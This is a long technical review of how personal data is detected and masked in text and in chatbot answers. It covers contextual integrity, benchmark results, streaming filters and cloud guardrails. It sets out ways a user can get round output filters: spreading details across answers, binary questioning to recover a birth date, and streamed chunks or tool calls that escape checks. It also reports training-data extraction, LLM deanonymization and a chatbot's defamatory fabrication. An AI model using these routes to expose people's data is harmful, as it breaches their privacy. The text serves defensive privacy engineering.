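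The nearest published test concerns tables. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, use a language model to find columns that contain types of personal data, such as addresses. The model then rates each of those columns again, using the whole table as context. The middle rating is for data that could identify someone when combined with other attributes. On 66 tables with 2,061 columns, they report a recall of 94%, compared with 63% for commercial tools, and far fewer false alarms.

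These results give little evidence about whether judging columns in combination catches more personal data. The second step considers only columns that the first step marked, so it can remove false alarms but cannot add a missed column. The gain in recall must come from better detection in the first step. If a table's job titles and villages together identify people, but neither is on the list of sensitive types, the method marks neither. Tables also make it easy to group details by person, because each row usually describes one person. In prose, the software has to infer from the wording which details belong to the same person.

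### Details spread over several answers

A user can collect these details from separate answers. In one answer, the model writes that Anna Kowalska lives in Leeds, which fits 35 other people and so passes the ten-person limit. In a later answer, it writes that the tenant was born on 03/04/1987, which fits about 2,400 people across the country and also passes. A user who knows that the tenant is Anna Kowalska now has her name, city and date of birth.

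The filter could group the details about each person as a conversation goes on, including those in the user's messages, since the name may appear only in the question. But it would then have to store the personal details it is meant to protect. It also could not follow a user who opens a new account or asks another company's chatbot.

A model can reveal a person's date of birth through answers that contain no personal details, which leaves a detector nothing to mark in any single answer. For example, a user who asks whether Anna Kowalska was born before 1 July 1986 gets the answer "No". Each such question can halve the number of remaining dates, so 15 questions are enough to find one date among 29,200, or about 80 years of dates.

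### Identity without a listed detail

Ordinary remarks can identify someone by the same arithmetic. To find one person among 69 million, a reader has to halve the number of candidates about 26 times, and each halving takes one bit of information. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that an American's ZIP code, sex and birth date supply 29.7 bits, more than the 28 to 29 needed to single out one person in the US population. He warns that adding the bits together assumes the details are independent, and some, such as sex and age, are not.

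Identifying information can come from details that aren't on any detector's list. "She conducts the choir and teaches physics at the school opposite" contains no name, date, number or address, but in a small town it may fit only one woman. Finding her would take local knowledge or an afternoon of searching, and for a long time the need for that effort gave some protection.

Language models have reduced the effort needed to identify someone from scattered details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, published by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues in February 2026, describes a system for matching pseudonymous online profiles that belong to the same person. Language models picked out identifying hints from ordinary posts, searched for similar profiles and compared the most likely candidates. When set so that 90% of its proposed matches were right, the system found up to 68%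 of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none. A whole profile offers many more hints than one chatbot answer, so these figures overstate the risk from a single reply. They are closer to the risk when a chatbot summarises years of someone's posts.

Grouping spans cannot solve this problem, because there are no spans to group. An operator could instead give the finished answer to a second language model, prompt it to identify the person, and rewrite the answer if it succeeds. That would catch some cases but require another model call. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the person cannot be identified, since a neighbour, a colleague or a newer model might have information that the second model lacks.

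## How the person concerned and the setting decide what is private

Counting how many people fit a description shows whether a reader could identify someone, but not whether that reader ought to have the information. Anna Kowalska's phone number belongs in a message to her dentist but not in an answer to a stranger. Some researchers therefore want filters to judge each disclosure by whom the detail concerns, who receives it and why.

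### Contextual integrity

The best-known theory behind this view is contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that suit its context. A later account, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Sharing is not a loss of privacy in itself. Landlords expect tenants to give details of their finances, for example, and nobody's privacy suffers. Five things describe a flow:

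- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information passes, such as with the subject's consent, in confidence, for payment or because the law requires it

Each person's role matters, and the same woman can be a patient, a tenant and a member of a choir. A flow of information respects privacy if all five items match the norms of its context, and changing just one can cause a breach. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the terms of the flow, because people on the street can no longer see who is watching them. She is replying to defenders of the cameras, who point out that any passer-by can see the people being filmed.

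A new practice that breaks a norm is only presumed to be wrong, since it may be better than the old one. Nissenbaum then weighs the interests of those affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. In medicine, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Protecting health can also count against a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

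Nissenbaum rejects any simple division of information into public and private, or sensitive and harmless, because such a division considers only one of the five items. Most detectors have the same limitation, since an entity type such as "phone number" gives only the type of information.

### The example sentence in three settings

Here is how the five items might look when a language model writes the sentence about Anna Kowalska in three different settings:

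| | Her own assistant | A stranger's question | A hospital letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | an assistant with access to her files | a public chatbot | a hospital that drafts letters with a model |
| Recipient | Anna | an unknown user | her family doctor |
| Subject | Anna, as the user | Anna, as a private individual | Anna, as a patient |
| Information | name, birth date, town, phone number | the same | the same, and that she is a patient |
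| Terms | she saved the details for her own use | she gave her number to a choir, for its members | in confidence, for her treatment |
| Reasonable output | unchanged | no details about her | unchanged |

If Anna asks her assistant to fill in a form, masked details are useless to her. If the assistant then sends the form to a shop, the recipient is now the shop, which may need only her phone number for a delivery.

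In the hospital letter, the birth date is one of the details the doctor most needs, because it distinguishes the patient from others with the same name. Ordinary details also become health data when they appear in the letter. If it comes from a cancer clinic, the patient's name alone suggests a diagnosis, and sending the same letter to her employer would be a serious breach.

A filter that receives only the sentence gets the same 88 characters each time. To decide whether the details are private, it would also need to know who is logged in, where the details came from and where the answer is going. A hospital can supply most of this, but the operator of a public chatbot rarely knows who is asking or why.

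### Hard cases for a detector

In OpenAI's sample email, Privacy Filter masked a product's launch date as if it concerned a private person. Under Nissenbaum's scheme, the date is not personal information because it has no subject. How much the mistake matters depends on the use. Removing one launch date from a training set does little harm, but a colleague who received the masked email would not see the date, which was the main thing the email was meant to confirm.

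A public figure's birth date is harmless in most settings, since any encyclopaedia gives it. OpenAI wants its model to leave public information unmasked, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*, the company warns that the model sometimes masks well-known people and organisations. The wording often doesn't show whether someone is a public figure. "Anna Kowalska was born on 03/04/1987" could describe a government minister or a dental nurse. A list of famous names would help, but it would also expose private people who share those names. Public figures also have private details, such as a minister's mobile number.

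Office addresses raise a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025), an earlier filter for training data can, for example, separate an official business address from a private person's contact details. Telkamp and Hulsebos tested a related skill in their study of tables. Having the open model Qwen3 14B reconsider each marked column in the context of the whole table raised precision from 0.57 to 0.73 and lowered recall only from 0.97 to 0.94. But some business addresses are also private. A self-employed piano teacher may work from her living room, and a violent former husband can use a woman's workplace address to find her.

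Hypothetical people need no protection, because there is nobody to harm. A law tutorial might begin, "Suppose a tenant called Anna Kowalska, born on 03/04/1987, stops paying her rent." The same goes for characters in stories, and masking Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street would be silly. However, a user could ask for a story in which Anna Kowalska of the Leeds choir reads out her phone number, and the model might use the real number from its training data. A fictional setting is therefore decent evidence that a name can stay but poor evidence that a phone number can. For British mobiles there is a simple partial solution. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reserves the numbers from 07700 900000 to 07700 900999 for drama, so a filter can let them through without judging whether the text is fiction. (The number in the example sentence is one of them.)

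Finally, a user may type her own name and phone number and ask for a cover letter. She is both the subject and the recipient, so masking her details would only spoil the letter. Software can check whether the number was in her message, but that does not show whose number it is, since people also paste in details about colleagues and tenants. Repeating the number can also do harm if the answer goes to someone else, for instance in an email the assistant sends.

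### Keeping only what the question needs

A detector can take context into account by keeping the details that a question requires and masking the rest. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PII-Bench*, tested this with 2,842 samples, each containing a description of one or more invented people and a question about them. For each sample, they chose one to three details at random and had a language model write a question that needed them. Human annotators then checked the results.

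GPT-4o was much better at finding personal data than at judging which details a question needed. On descriptions of a single person, it had an F1 of 0.893 for finding details and assigning them the right type and person. For picking out the details that the question needed, its F1 was 0.627 with a plain prompt and 0.716 with the best prompting method, while trained graduate students reached 0.951. The tested version dates from August 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

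When Shen and colleagues masked every personal detail in 200 descriptions, the quality of GPT-4o's answers fell to 0.52, on a scale where 1 means as good as with the original text. Masking only the unneeded details hid 83% of the personal data and kept quality at 0.89.

In *CAPID*, Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026) object that the questions in PII-Bench mention the relevant details too openly and all concern jobs. They built a broader dataset in which the link between the personal details and the question is less obvious. In one example, a warehouse supervisor with back pain, who lives in Springfield and has two children, asks how to reduce fatigue after long shifts. The job and the back pain should stay, and the town and the children should be masked.

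To make such examples, they paired 13 types of detail in all 78 possible ways and had language models invent topics for which both types in a pair would matter. For each topic, the models wrote a situation containing the relevant details, added unrelated facts about the person, and removed hints from the question. Five annotators corrected the labels, counting a detail as relevant only if the question was impossible or extremely hard to answer without it. This produced 2,107 training samples and 200 test samples.

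Ponomarenko and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for an organisation to run itself, and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini. The scores below give the share of correctly located details that each model rightly judged to be relevant or irrelevant:

| Test set | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 200 synthetic samples | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 150 posts from Reddit | 0.80 | 0.69 |

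The Reddit result is less reassuring for privacy than it looks, because the trained model correctly classified only 68% of the details that annotators considered irrelevant and would have left about a third of them visible. But when GPT-4 answered the Reddit questions, a judging model preferred the answers given with only the irrelevant details masked to those given with all personal data masked in about 80% of cases. The judge saw the unmasked text, which may have favoured answers that used more of the details.

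The data that people needed to share was often sensitive. In the dataset, 56% of the health details were relevant to the question, compared with 1% of the names and none of the identity codes. A filter trained on these labels would therefore tend to keep a diagnosis and remove the name, roughly the opposite of what most pattern-based detectors do.

Both datasets cover what users send to a model, and the method is hard to apply to the model's output. When people ask about their own lives, a detail's relevance is a fair guide to whether they want to share it. But if a stranger asks how to reach Anna Kowalska, her phone number is the most relevant detail, so an output filter that kept whatever the question needed would disclose it.

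### Labels from relations

A filter can also judge a detail by its links to people and organisations, without using a question at all. Lee (2026), in *ReCoPII*, does this with Korean documents such as contracts, medical records and support messages. Each document gets a list of relations, for example between a phone number and its owner, and each relation gets a label that says whether it reveals something about an individual. If a detail has *n* relations, of which *p* are personal, the rule is:

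keep the detail if n ≥ 1 and p = 0; otherwise mask it

Applied to the number in the example sentence, the rule gives these results:

| Relations found for 07700 900142 | n | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | mask |
| booking line of a taxi firm | 1 | 0 | keep |
| Anna Kowalska's mobile | 1 | 1 | mask |
| both | 2 | 1 | mask |

One of Lee's documents contains two bank accounts linked to the same company. The rule masks the account where an employee receives wages and keeps the one where the company receives insurance premiums from customers.

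The source documents contained few details that could safely stay, so Lee had GPT-4o-mini write extra sentences with placeholders for such details. Ordinary software filled in the values, and another language model checked the finished text without seeing the intended labels. This produced 1,857 documents. In a sample of 300, four annotators agreed with 88.4% of the "keep" labels. Lee also labelled versions of the same documents by the rule of the SPY test set, which protects only the author's data. The annotators agreed with 26.3% of those "keep" labels.

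Lee then trained detectors on the new data. In the results below, "over-masked" is the share of harmless mentions that a system at least partly masked, and "leaked" is the share of private mentions that it left at least partly visible.

| System | Over-masked | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that masks everything it finds | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with three examples | 28.3% | 24.3% |
| Trained system that predicts relations first | 2.4% | 1.2% |
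| Trained system that decides directly | 1.1% | 1.1% |

These figures overstate how well the trained systems perform, because nearly all the harmless mentions were in the added sentences and a model could learn to recognise their style. Lee checked this with 402 documents that a separate program had generated as a whole. Over-masking by the trained systems rose to between 11% and 34%, depending on the detector and the version, while leakage stayed below 5%. That is still much better than masking everything.

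The dataset also covers some hard cases poorly. None of its 1,576 birth dates is labeled "keep", so a model trained on it has no example of a public figure's birthday that should stay. Only 58 of its 2,725 names are labeled "keep", and most of those are there because Lee added public references and made-up people in hypothetical examples.

### Protection for each person

Many texts concern several people, and a filter can protect one while exposing another. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, present SPIA, a test set that scores protection person by person. It contains 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online texts, which together mention 1,712 people. After a system has masked a text, a language model tries to work out 15 kinds of detail about everyone in it, such as age, job and nationality.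 If *O<sub>i</sub>* is the number of details about person *i* in the original and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the number that the model can still infer, then for *N* people:

collective protection = 1 − ΣA<sub>i</sub> / ΣO<sub>i</sub>

individual protection = (1/N) Σ(1 − A<sub>i</sub>/O<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose a text gives eight details about Anna and two about her brother Piotr. After masking, a reader can still infer two of Anna's and both of Piotr's. Collective protection is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. Individual protection is the average of 0.75 for Anna and 0 for Piotr, or 0.375. It is lower because it gives Piotr, whom the masking did not protect, the same weight as Anna.

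On the court judgments, a token classifier masked 94% of the tokens that belonged to personal data, but its collective protection score was only 0.33. GPT-4.1, prompted to remove personal data, scored 0.67. The classifier's score shows that much of the masked information could still be inferred from the remaining text. It does not mean that two thirds of the people were identifiable, because the measure gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number.

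Oh and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly rewrites a text to protect one chosen person, here the applicant who brought the case. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, protection was 0.47 for the applicant and 0.36 for everyone in the judgment. The second figure includes the applicant, so protection for the other people alone was probably even lower. The pattern was reversed in the short online texts, perhaps because hiding an author's family life also hides the family.

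### Can anyone check these judgements?

A regular expression gives the same result every time, and an auditor can read it. Critics doubt that judgements about context can be as predictable. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, considers what would happen if courts adopted Nissenbaum's theory as law. Judges would have to decide what the context is and weigh values such as freedom, efficiency and security with no ranking among them. Supporters of the theory compare a Google search to research in a public library, but Google might describe the user as a customer, and both descriptions are partly true. Diamantis expects companies with more money and more lawyers to win such arguments over time. An output filter has a similar weakness if the company that describes the context also profits from fuller answers.

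The datasets give this objection some support. Ponomarenko and colleagues found relevance hard to judge in real Reddit posts, partly because some questions, such as those about immigration, may need an expert. They therefore wrote the questions for 100 of the 150 posts themselves to make the right labels clear, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about cases where people would disagree. In Lee's study, three language models accepted only 35% of the "keep" decisions, far fewer than the human annotators did. The models and the humans had slightly different tasks, but the gap is a reason for caution about using one language model to audit another. Oh and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on more than 90% of values, but those annotators were establishing facts about people, such as their jobs, rather than deciding what a reader should be told.

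Nissenbaum attributes much of the disagreement to incomplete descriptions. In two large surveys, she and Kirsten Martin varied the details of short scenarios and found that all five items affected people's judgements. When a scenario left one out, people could fill the gap differently. On this view, "May a chatbot reveal a birth date?" has no settled answer because the question is incomplete, while "May a hospital give a patient's birth date to her family doctor, in confidence, for treatment?" is easy to answer. Nissenbaum adds that software for a narrow setting can fix some of the five items in advance. In a hospital system, for example, the subject is nearly always a patient.

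Written rules can make the decisions easier to check. Telkamp and Hulsebos gave GPT-4o-mini the data-sharing rules that applied to each of 23 tables of humanitarian data. Its precision at recognising sensitive tables rose from 0.47 to 0.69, and the model still missed none of them. It had to cite the rule behind each decision, and two experts who reviewed the explanations found them accurate and useful.

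Similarly, when Lee's relation-based systems masked something harmless, an auditor could usually trace the error to a specific relation. In most cases, that relation was not in the annotations. For instance, the software might have linked a company's phone number to one of its employees. The version that decides directly what to mask makes slightly fewer errors but gives no such explanation.

These replies work best for hospitals, banks and aid agencies, which know who will receive a text and can write down the terms. The operator of a public chatbot usually knows neither the recipient nor the terms, so its filter has to treat most readers as strangers.

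## Filtering a model's answers before the user sees them

Checking a chatbot's answers is harder than scanning stored documents. A tenancy application, for example, is complete before anyone scans it, and its details usually belong to the person it names. A chatbot writes its answer while the user waits, the details may be made up, and the context needed to interpret them may be in the user's question. Some products also display the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the filter has to check that too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) therefore counts personal data from the prompt that reappears in either the reasoning or the final answer.

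### How often the details are real

Counting details that look personal is much easier than finding out whether they are real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" nearly always produces text formatted like an email address, whether or not the address exists. The study therefore counted an address as leaked only if it appeared in the model's training data. By that standard, GPT-J-6B, an older open model, leaked 374 different addresses in 5,000 replies, averaged over three runs. All of them came from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The prompts invited email addresses, so this is not the rate for ordinary conversations.

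Checking whether an answer copies training text takes more work when the developer keeps the training data secret. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) compared model output with a searchable collection of text built for the purpose, and also used manual web searches for 500 strings that might have been memorised. These checks confirmed that ChatGPT was reproducing training text. A match proves that a phone number was once published, but not that it still works or belongs to the person named in the answer.

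Evidence on newer models is more limited. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as especially likely to leak. It bases this partly on how common all three are in C4, a 305 GB collection of web text that many developers train on. A model could have memorised such details from C4, but their frequency there doesn't show how often it repeats them. The researchers also gave Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, ten prompts asking for such details.

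*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports that a detector marked personal data in 0.5% to 1.2% of synthetic texts from language models. Nobody checked whether the details were real, and the researchers treat the figure only as a measure of how often models produce sensitive-looking text.

A model can also leak personal data in a language other than the one it learned the data in. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) further trained three small open models on synthetic English texts containing personal details. They then asked the models about those details in English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Chinese.

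Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, averages the scores of the correct tokens, which depend on how highly the model ranks each one among all possible next tokens. A correct token scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. If a model ranked "07700" first and "900142" fourth, the phone number would score (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.625.

Email addresses typically scored above 0.49 in every language. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 0.561 in English and 0.537 in Chinese. Scores for job titles varied more between languages, perhaps because job titles, unlike email addresses, have to be translated. The models were trained on the same texts ten times, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a commercial chatbot leaks data. They do suggest that an operator whose records are all in English still needs a filter that works in every language its chatbot can answer in.

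### Details that may belong to nobody

If a model's answer gives a phone number for Anna Kowalska, a detector cannot tell from the digits whether the model memorised the number or made it up. The filter could search for the number in the user's message and any retrieved documents, and if it is there, the model probably copied it. If it isn't, the number may be Anna's, someone else's or unassigned.

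Masking a phone number is sensible even if the filter can't tell whether the model made it up, because a made-up number can do harm too. If one in ten possible mobile numbers were in use (a figure chosen for illustration), one in ten made-up numbers would reach somebody's phone.

False statements about people are harder to deal with. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, ChatGPT had falsely told Holmen that he had killed two of his sons and been jailed for 21 years. The complaint alleges a breach of the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. On 14 October 2026, Jansen reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was now handling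 the complaint.

The Decoder reported that noyb had released a screenshot but not the whole conversation, so outsiders could not check whether earlier messages had influenced the answer. The outlet could not reproduce the claim with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off and that other accounts could produce the same falsehood. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, and noyb attributes the change to the chatbot's internet access.

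People also disagree about when an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen says it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen gave his full name and resembled his real life in some respects, so a reader could easily have taken it as fact.

A detector would probably have marked Holmen's name in that answer, but most detectors have no entity type for a false accusation. Masking the name does not help if the user typed it in the question, because the user will still know whom "[NAME] killed two of his sons" refers to. The filter would have to block the whole answer or check the claim against a reliable source, which requires much more than finding spans.

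### Streaming

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. A filter cannot take back text it has already passed on, so it has to hold some text until it can tell whether a span is complete.

A filter that checks each chunk separately can miss personal data split across two chunks. If it checks the example sentence in chunks of 80 characters, the first chunk ends with "07700" and the second is " 900142." Neither contains a whole phone number, so a pattern for phone numbers matches neither, and the reader sees all eleven digits.

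A better filter always holds back the most recent characters and searches them together with each new one. It recognises the phone number when the full stop arrives, which shows that no more digits follow. The table assumes that the model writes 200 characters a second and that the search takes no time.

| Characters held back | Added delay | Part of the number already displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 07700 900142 |
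| 6 | 0.03 s | 07700 |
| 12 | 0.06 s | none |
| 88 (the whole sentence) | 0.44 s | none |
| 1,000 | 5 s | none |

A twelve-character buffer is enough here because the number is twelve characters long, including the space. A street address needs a longer buffer. A filter that uses only patterns can reduce the delay by holding text back only when it might be the start of a match, such as a zero, and releasing it as soon as the match fails.

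Names take longer to label because their meaning may depend on the text that follows. Each layer of OpenAI's Privacy Filter can use up to 128 later tokens. At about four characters per token, the model in this example would need 2.6 seconds to generate them. Labelling a name sooner leaves the filter with less context. A general-purpose language model that takes several seconds per check is even harder to use on an answer as it streams.

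Streaming also limits how a filter can handle combinations of personal data, such as a name and a birth date. If "Anna Kowalska" is already on the screen when the birth date arrives, the filter can only mask the date, even if the operator would rather hide the name.

Amazon and Microsoft let operators choose between speed and protection. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's filter. The default mode holds each chunk of the answer until the filter has scanned it. The asynchronous mode sends text immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a problem, but it cannot mask personal data. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice for its Azure cloud service, where the asynchronous filter guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The application can then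 remove the text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. Neither company's guide states whether consecutive chunks overlap, so operators should test whether the filter catches a phone number split between two chunks.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to different AI services. By default, it withholds the entire answer until a scan is complete and then delivers it all at once, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*. This gives the detector the most context, but users can't read the answer as it is generated.

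### Azure, Bedrock and Model Armor

The three largest cloud companies sell output filters that differ in what they detect and how they handle it. Microsoft offers a personal data filter for models on Azure. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes Bedrock Guardrails, the set of checks that includes Amazon's filter. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that screens prompts and answers. The service has a basic mode and an advanced mode that uses Google's Sensitive Data Protection.

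| | Azure | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor, basic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | names, contact details, birth dates, places, financial data, and identity numbers from over 50 countries | 31 built-in types, plus the operator's own patterns | six, all financial numbers, American identifiers or Google Cloud credentials |
| Actions | flag, or block the whole answer | flag, mask, or block the whole answer | log, or block the whole answer |
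| Types that fit the example sentence | name, birth date, city, phone number | name, phone number | none |

Azure's filter has the widest coverage of the example sentence, with a type for all four details, but if the operator chooses to block any of them, the user loses the whole answer. Bedrock can return "{NAME} was born on 03/04/1987, lives in Leeds and can be reached on {PHONE}". It leaves the birth date and city because it has no type for birth dates and its definition of an address excludes a city mentioned alone. An operator can add a pattern for dates, but it would mask appointment dates too.

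Model Armor's basic mode would let the sentence through unchanged. The advanced mode can look for many more types of personal data and mask them, but masking isn't available in every setup. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Model Armor doesn't return masked text when it runs inside Google's platform for Gemini models. Instead, it either logs the match or blocks the answer.

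Language coverage also varies. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists 17 languages for the personal data filter, including Polish, and warns that the guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. Ukrainian and Welsh are not among the 17, although the product's Standard tier can check both for harmful content. It could therefore catch hate speech in a Welsh answer but miss a phone number. Google Cloud says that its service's language coverage depends on the types of personal data the operator chooses. Microsoft's separate detection service defaults to English unless the operator specifies another language.

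A filter can miss personal data even when its detector is accurate. Bedrock's filter does not check the data that a model passes to a tool, so if a model uses a tool to write Anna Kowalska's phone number into a file, the number stays unmasked. AWS also advises against submitting single words or short phrases because its detector needs context, so the filter may miss a phone number that is a chatbot's entire answer.

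Model Armor checks each prompt and answer separately, so it cannot detect details that identify someone only when combined over a conversation. If the service fails or is unreachable, Google's Gemini platform skips the check and delivers the answer. This keeps the chatbot running, but a hospital might prefer to withhold unchecked answers.

None of the three vendors' guides gives precision or recall for its personal data filter. A long list of personal data types is therefore weak evidence of good protection, and an operator needs to test the filters on its own chatbot's answers.

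### One label for a whole answer

Cloud filters often include safety classifiers, which judge a text as a whole. Model Armor, for example, rates an answer for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, and the operator sets the confidence level at which a rating counts as a violation. These categories do not include privacy, but a developer could train the same kind of classifier to give an answer a single "privacy" label.

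Such a classifier could handle cases that have no span to mark. For example, it could learn that the earlier remark about the choir conductor who teaches physics describes an identifiable woman. If it also received the user's question, it could distinguish a request for a company's booking line from a request for a private person's mobile number.

The drawback is that a single label does not show which part of the answer is the problem. In the example sentence, the filter can use a span detector to mask the phone number and keep the rest, but with only a "privacy" label it has to block the whole answer, let it through or have a model rewrite it. The label is also harder to audit, since a reviewer can't tell whether the phone number or the town caused it. An operator could use both, using the classifier to decide whether an answer discloses too much and the detector to find what to mask.

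The two kinds of system also need different tests. A detector that finds three of the four details in the example sentence has a recall of 0.75, measured by span, while a classifier that flags the sentence has a recall of 1, measured by answer. The two figures are not comparable, because a system can score high by answer and still miss many details.

### When most answers are clean

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 50 of them contain personal data that it should not disclose. This rate of 0.5% is the lower of the two in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*. A filter that has a recall of 0.9 and wrongly flags 2% of clean answers would catch 45 of the 50, but it would also flag 199 clean answers.

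| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with personal data | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean answers | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flagged answers contain personal data, so precision is 18%. More than four in five alarms are false because there are 199 times as many clean answers as answers with personal data. If *p* is the share of answers with personal data, *r* is recall and *a* is the share of clean answers that the filter wrongly flags, then:

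precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

The same filter would have much higher precision on a hospital's letters. If 5,000 of 10,000 letters contained personal data, it would correctly flag 4,500 of them and wrongly flag 100 clean ones, for a precision of 98%. Precision on a test set full of personal data is therefore a poor predictor of how many false alarms a chatbot's users will get.

When few answers contain personal data, false alarms also inflate surveys of model output. Anyone who used this filter to measure leakage would report personal data in 2.4% of answers, almost five times the true share. The 0.5% to 1.2% reported in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* also comes from a detector, and false alarms may account for a good part of it.

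The harm from false alarms depends on what the filter does with flagged answers. Blocking them would deprive 199 people of a harmless answer, while masking would remove only a few words from each. Lowering the false alarm rate improves precision more than raising recall does. At a rate of 0.1%, the limit that Hsu and Berlin set for each type in their tests, the filter would flag about 10 clean answers instead of 199, and precision would rise to 82%.

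Another option is to run a second detector on only the flagged answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.0087 per text in the hospital study. At that price, checking the 244 flagged answers would cost about $2, compared with $87 for all 10,000. If the second detector had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, about 41 true alarms and 4 false ones would remain. Precision would be 91%, but recall would fall to 81%. In practice, the two detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging product names that look like people's names, so more false alarms would remain.

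### Filtering or training the model to withhold

A developer can also change the model so that it does not produce personal data. This adds no delay, and it can in principle cover facts that have no fixed format. A filter, however, can catch a phone number regardless of where the model got it, and an operator can change the filter's rules in minutes.

The evidence that changing the model itself reduces personal data in its output is mixed. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* reports that newer models such as GPT-4o-mini produce fewer detectable personal details than older ones such as GPT-2, and suggests better instruction-following and alignment training as likely reasons. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for any one cause. Alignment training also did not stop ChatGPT from reproducing training text in the 2023 extraction study.

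Developers can also edit a finished model. Dong and colleagues tested DEPN, a method that switches off neurons (small computing units inside the model) linked to private data. It lowered the leakage score by 23.2% in English but only by 10.0% to 13.8% in the other five languages. They found that the models process private information in middle layers that the languages largely share, then put it into a specific language in later layers. Their own method switches off both shared and language-specific neurons. It lowered the score by 23.3% to 31.6%, so most of the measured risk remained.

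Filters have scored higher. In the tests of hospital notes and synthetic text described earlier, the best detectors removed more than 96% of the personal details. But those tests used documents, and a chatbot can express the same fact in many ways. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which a filter blocked every exact copy of memorised text, but the model could still reveal the information in slightly altered form. This is a serious problem for a filter that compares answers with a list of known strings. It is less serious for one that recognises any phone number, but neither kind is sure to catch a paraphrased diagnosis.

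Sometimes a developer can offer only a filter. In an earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, a person wanted a wrong date of birth corrected. According to heise online, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, only block certain prompts. Blocking can stop a false date from appearing, but it does not give the user the correct date.

Combining training with a filter reduces the number of leaks but makes each alarm less reliable. If training cut the number of answers containing personal data from 50 to 10 in 10,000, the same filter would miss 1 of them instead of 5. It would still flag about 200 clean answers, so its precision would fall from 18% to 4%. An operator who judged the filter by its precision might then switch it off, even though it would still catch most of the leaks that training had failed to prevent.

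## Where detection accuracy falls off

Developers test their detectors on different texts, with different lists of personal data types and different matching rules, so their scores don't show which method works best. REDACT, a test set in 25 languages that Vats and colleagues released in June 2026, allows a direct comparison because they ran a rule-based detector, two small trained models and two general-purpose language models on the same 1,000 texts.

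### Five detectors on the same texts

To find out which conditions make detectors fail, Vats and colleagues varied nine properties of a text, including its language, subject, format, length and density of personal data. Covering every combination would have taken 10,886,400 texts, so they aimed instead to cover every pair of values, such as a log entry in Hindi or a very long log entry. Their 13,427 texts include 98.2% of the possible pairs.

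Four annotators used Claude Opus 4.6 to list the forms that each type of personal data can take in each language. A language model then wrote the texts around invented details. Human checkers agreed with 99.1% of the type labels in a sample of 510 details. In another 25 texts, fewer than 3.3% of the details they found lacked a label.

The 1,000 texts for the comparison include 40 in each language:

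| Detector | F1, partial match | F1, exact match | Mean F1 over the 51 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 |

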